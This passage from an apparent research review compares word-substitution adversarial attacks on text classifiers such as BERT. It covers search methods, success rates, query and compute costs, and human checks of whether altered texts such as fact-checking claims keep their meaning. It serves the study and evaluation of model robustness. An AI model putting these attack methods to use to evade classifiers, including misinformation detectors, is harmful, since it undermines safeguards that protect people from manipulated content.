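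They tested all of this against BERT on short film reviews and SNLI, first using embedding candidates with Yoo and colleagues' constraints, then using the 50 nearest neighbours as candidates with no constraints. The table gives the results for film reviews.

| Search | With constraints: success (%) | Queries | Without: success (%) | Queries | Words replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6 | 35 | 100 | 1,112 | 9.2 |
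| Beam, width 8 | 21.8 | 175 | 100 | 2,504 | 8.9 |
| Ranking by unknown-word token | 17.8 | 30 | 99.6 | 154 | 16.6 |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4 | 33 | 97.9 | 119 | 17.8 |
| Random candidate, one pass | 11.5 | 5 | 68.3 | 12 | 50.6 |
| Farthest candidate, one pass | 12.3 | 5 | 78.3 | 11 | 27.1 |
| Random candidates, repeated | 17.3 | 15 | 98.7 | 16 | 37.5 |

Berger and colleagues argue that the benchmark is unsuitable for studying search methods. The constraints allow so few words that picking one at random is nearly as good as picking the best, and when the constraints are removed, the target models are so fragile that almost any attack works.

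That is largely right for these two tests, because the searches can't be ranked when their success rates are all near 20% or all near 100%. But Berger and colleagues chose the part of the benchmark where the search matters least, with neither long texts nor HowNet candidates. Yoo and colleagues used HowNet on the same short reviews and found success rates ranging from 48.8% to 82.4%.

"Suffice" also overstates the results. A single pass with the farthest candidate succeeds just over half as often as the wide beam. Only repeated sampling succeeds about as often as the ranked searches, and Berger and colleagues had to let it change the same word more than once, which the other searches are not allowed to do. Without constraints, it flips nearly every label with 16 queries, but it replaces 37.5% of the words, compared with about 9% for greedy and beam search. In a 20-word review, that is seven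 or eight words instead of two. Comparing only success rates misses that a better search finds a smaller change even when every search succeeds.

### What a query count leaves out

An attacker's real cost per text has at least four parts:

cost = *Q*·*c*_*Q* + *B*·*c*_*B* + *K*·*c*_*K* + *S*/*N*.

*Q* is the number of queries, *B* the number of backward passes and *K* the number of constraint checks. Each is multiplied by the resources that one such operation uses. *S* is the resources used for preparation, such as training a surrogate, which the attacker can spread over *N* texts. Most papers report only *Q*.

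How much this distorts a comparison depends on who is attacking. The number of queries matters most to an outsider, while total computing time matters to a developer testing a model in-house. Gradient ranking seems efficient by both measures, because a single backward pass replaced about 132 queries per Yelp review. GBDA spends much more computing time on gradients, with 1,000 backward passes per text.

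Constraint checks can make a hard search look easy by lowering its query count. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints, the ranked search went from 77 queries to 27, because an attacker never sends rejected texts to the target. The attacker still had to generate and check those texts. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack uses 75% fewer queries than earlier ones, but they report that it is only 50% faster. Its query count doesn't include running the sentence encoder that groups the candidates or training the attention model. Preparation can also require queries, such as the 112,000 that He and colleagues used to copy an AG News classifier.

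Yoo and colleagues also leave failed attacks out of their query averages. Suppose a search succeeds on 40 texts out of 100 with 50 queries each, and uses 200 queries on each of the 60 failures. The reported average is 50, but the attacker has sent 14,000 queries for 40 successes, or 350 per success. Each search's average also covers a different set of texts, so a search that succeeds on harder texts appears to need more queries.

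Papers can report very different query counts for the same search. For the genetic algorithm against BERT on short reviews with embedding candidates, Yoo and colleagues report 516 queries, and Berger and colleagues report 2,659 under what should be the same constraints. On SNLI, the figures are 78 and 1,329. For greedy search, the two papers' query counts agree almost exactly.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares its own genetic search, GAversary, with two ranked searches, BAE and A2T, on short film reviews, and reports both query counts and running times. The success rates below are calculated from the reported accuracies, and the times are totals for a subset of the reviews.

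| Target | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 64%, 59 queries, 666 s | 42%, 16 queries, 117 s | 92%, 92 queries, 66 s |
| LSTM | 68%, 57 queries, 492 s | 50%, 14 queries, 116 s | 91%, 89 queries, 98 s |
| BERT | 57%, 63 queries, 1,484 s | 29%, 18 queries, 400 s | 77%, 133 queries, 1,547 s |

GAversary used the most queries against the convolutional network but took the least time. Each query to such a small model is fast, whereas BAE has to run BERT to find its candidates. Both ranked searches also check each text with a sentence encoder, which GAversary does not do. Against BERT, where each query is slow, GAversary took the longest.

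The query counts look too low. GAversary starts with 60 texts according to the method description, or 20 according to the list of settings, and mutates each text five times. Even 20 texts would need 100 mutations before the first generation, and each mutation queries the target to compare several candidates. That should take more than the average of 92 queries, unless the count leaves out repeated texts.

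### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Singh and colleagues' experiment also seems to be the closest recent work comes to comparing all three families, but none of its searches is gradient-based, because A2T uses the gradient only to rank words. All the targets are old types of model. Each attack also has its own candidates and constraints. GAversary replaced 20.7% of the words in its attacks on BERT, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T, and in one text it changed "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping". Its higher success rate may come from looser candidates and constraints as much as from the genetic algorithm.

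Other recent tests hold more conditions equal but are narrower. Guo and colleagues gave all their label-only attacks the same first stage and the same budgets, but the two score-access attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, search in different spaces. *PivotAttack* and *OASIS* also fix the budget and include a language model from 2024, but again only for label-only attacks. *JevAdvBench* (2026) includes greedy word replacement and beam search among twelve methods. It sends every unchanged question to the target twice and doesn't count an attack as a success if the target got the question wrong either time, which is a useful precaution with models whose answers vary. But one method, a greedy search over characters, used 633,022 queries, while the other eleven used 381,284 in total.

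Ready-made attacks are still the usual test for defences. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests its detector of changed texts against TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler. That range is sensible for testing a detector, but a difference in results between two of these attacks doesn't show which search is better. In the documentation page *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing ready-made attacks directly for this reason.

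There seems to be no controlled comparison from 2025 or 2026 that tests gradient-based, sampling-based and enumeration-based search on a current language model with the same candidates, constraints and measure of search effort. The best evidence on how the searches rank is still the 2020 benchmark, and the newer of its target models dates from 2018.

Human checks have continued, and at least one very successful attack did poorly in them. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) combined beam search with candidates from a masked language model and also allowed the attacker to delete words. They attacked classifiers for five tasks, including fact-checking and detecting rumours and propaganda. They claim a success rate of over 99%, but their results include 80% for BERT on rumours and 97% overall.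 In one variant they ranked the words with LIME, which takes 500 queries per text before the first replacement.

Human judges examined a sample of the changed texts and found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. All of these texts came from the fact-checking task, and 96% targeted a version of RoBERTa trained to withstand attacks. On that task and target, the attack had succeeded every time, and its texts had scored 0.84 out of 1 on the automatic measure of meaning. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model often produced antonyms or other words that fit the sentence but not its meaning, and that deletions caused much of the nonsense.

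Maheshwary and colleagues reported a far better result in 2021, when their evaluators gave 94% of changed IMDB reviews the original label. The tasks may explain much of the difference. A long film review can contain several bad synonyms and still be clearly favourable, but a single wrong word can change whether a factual claim is true.
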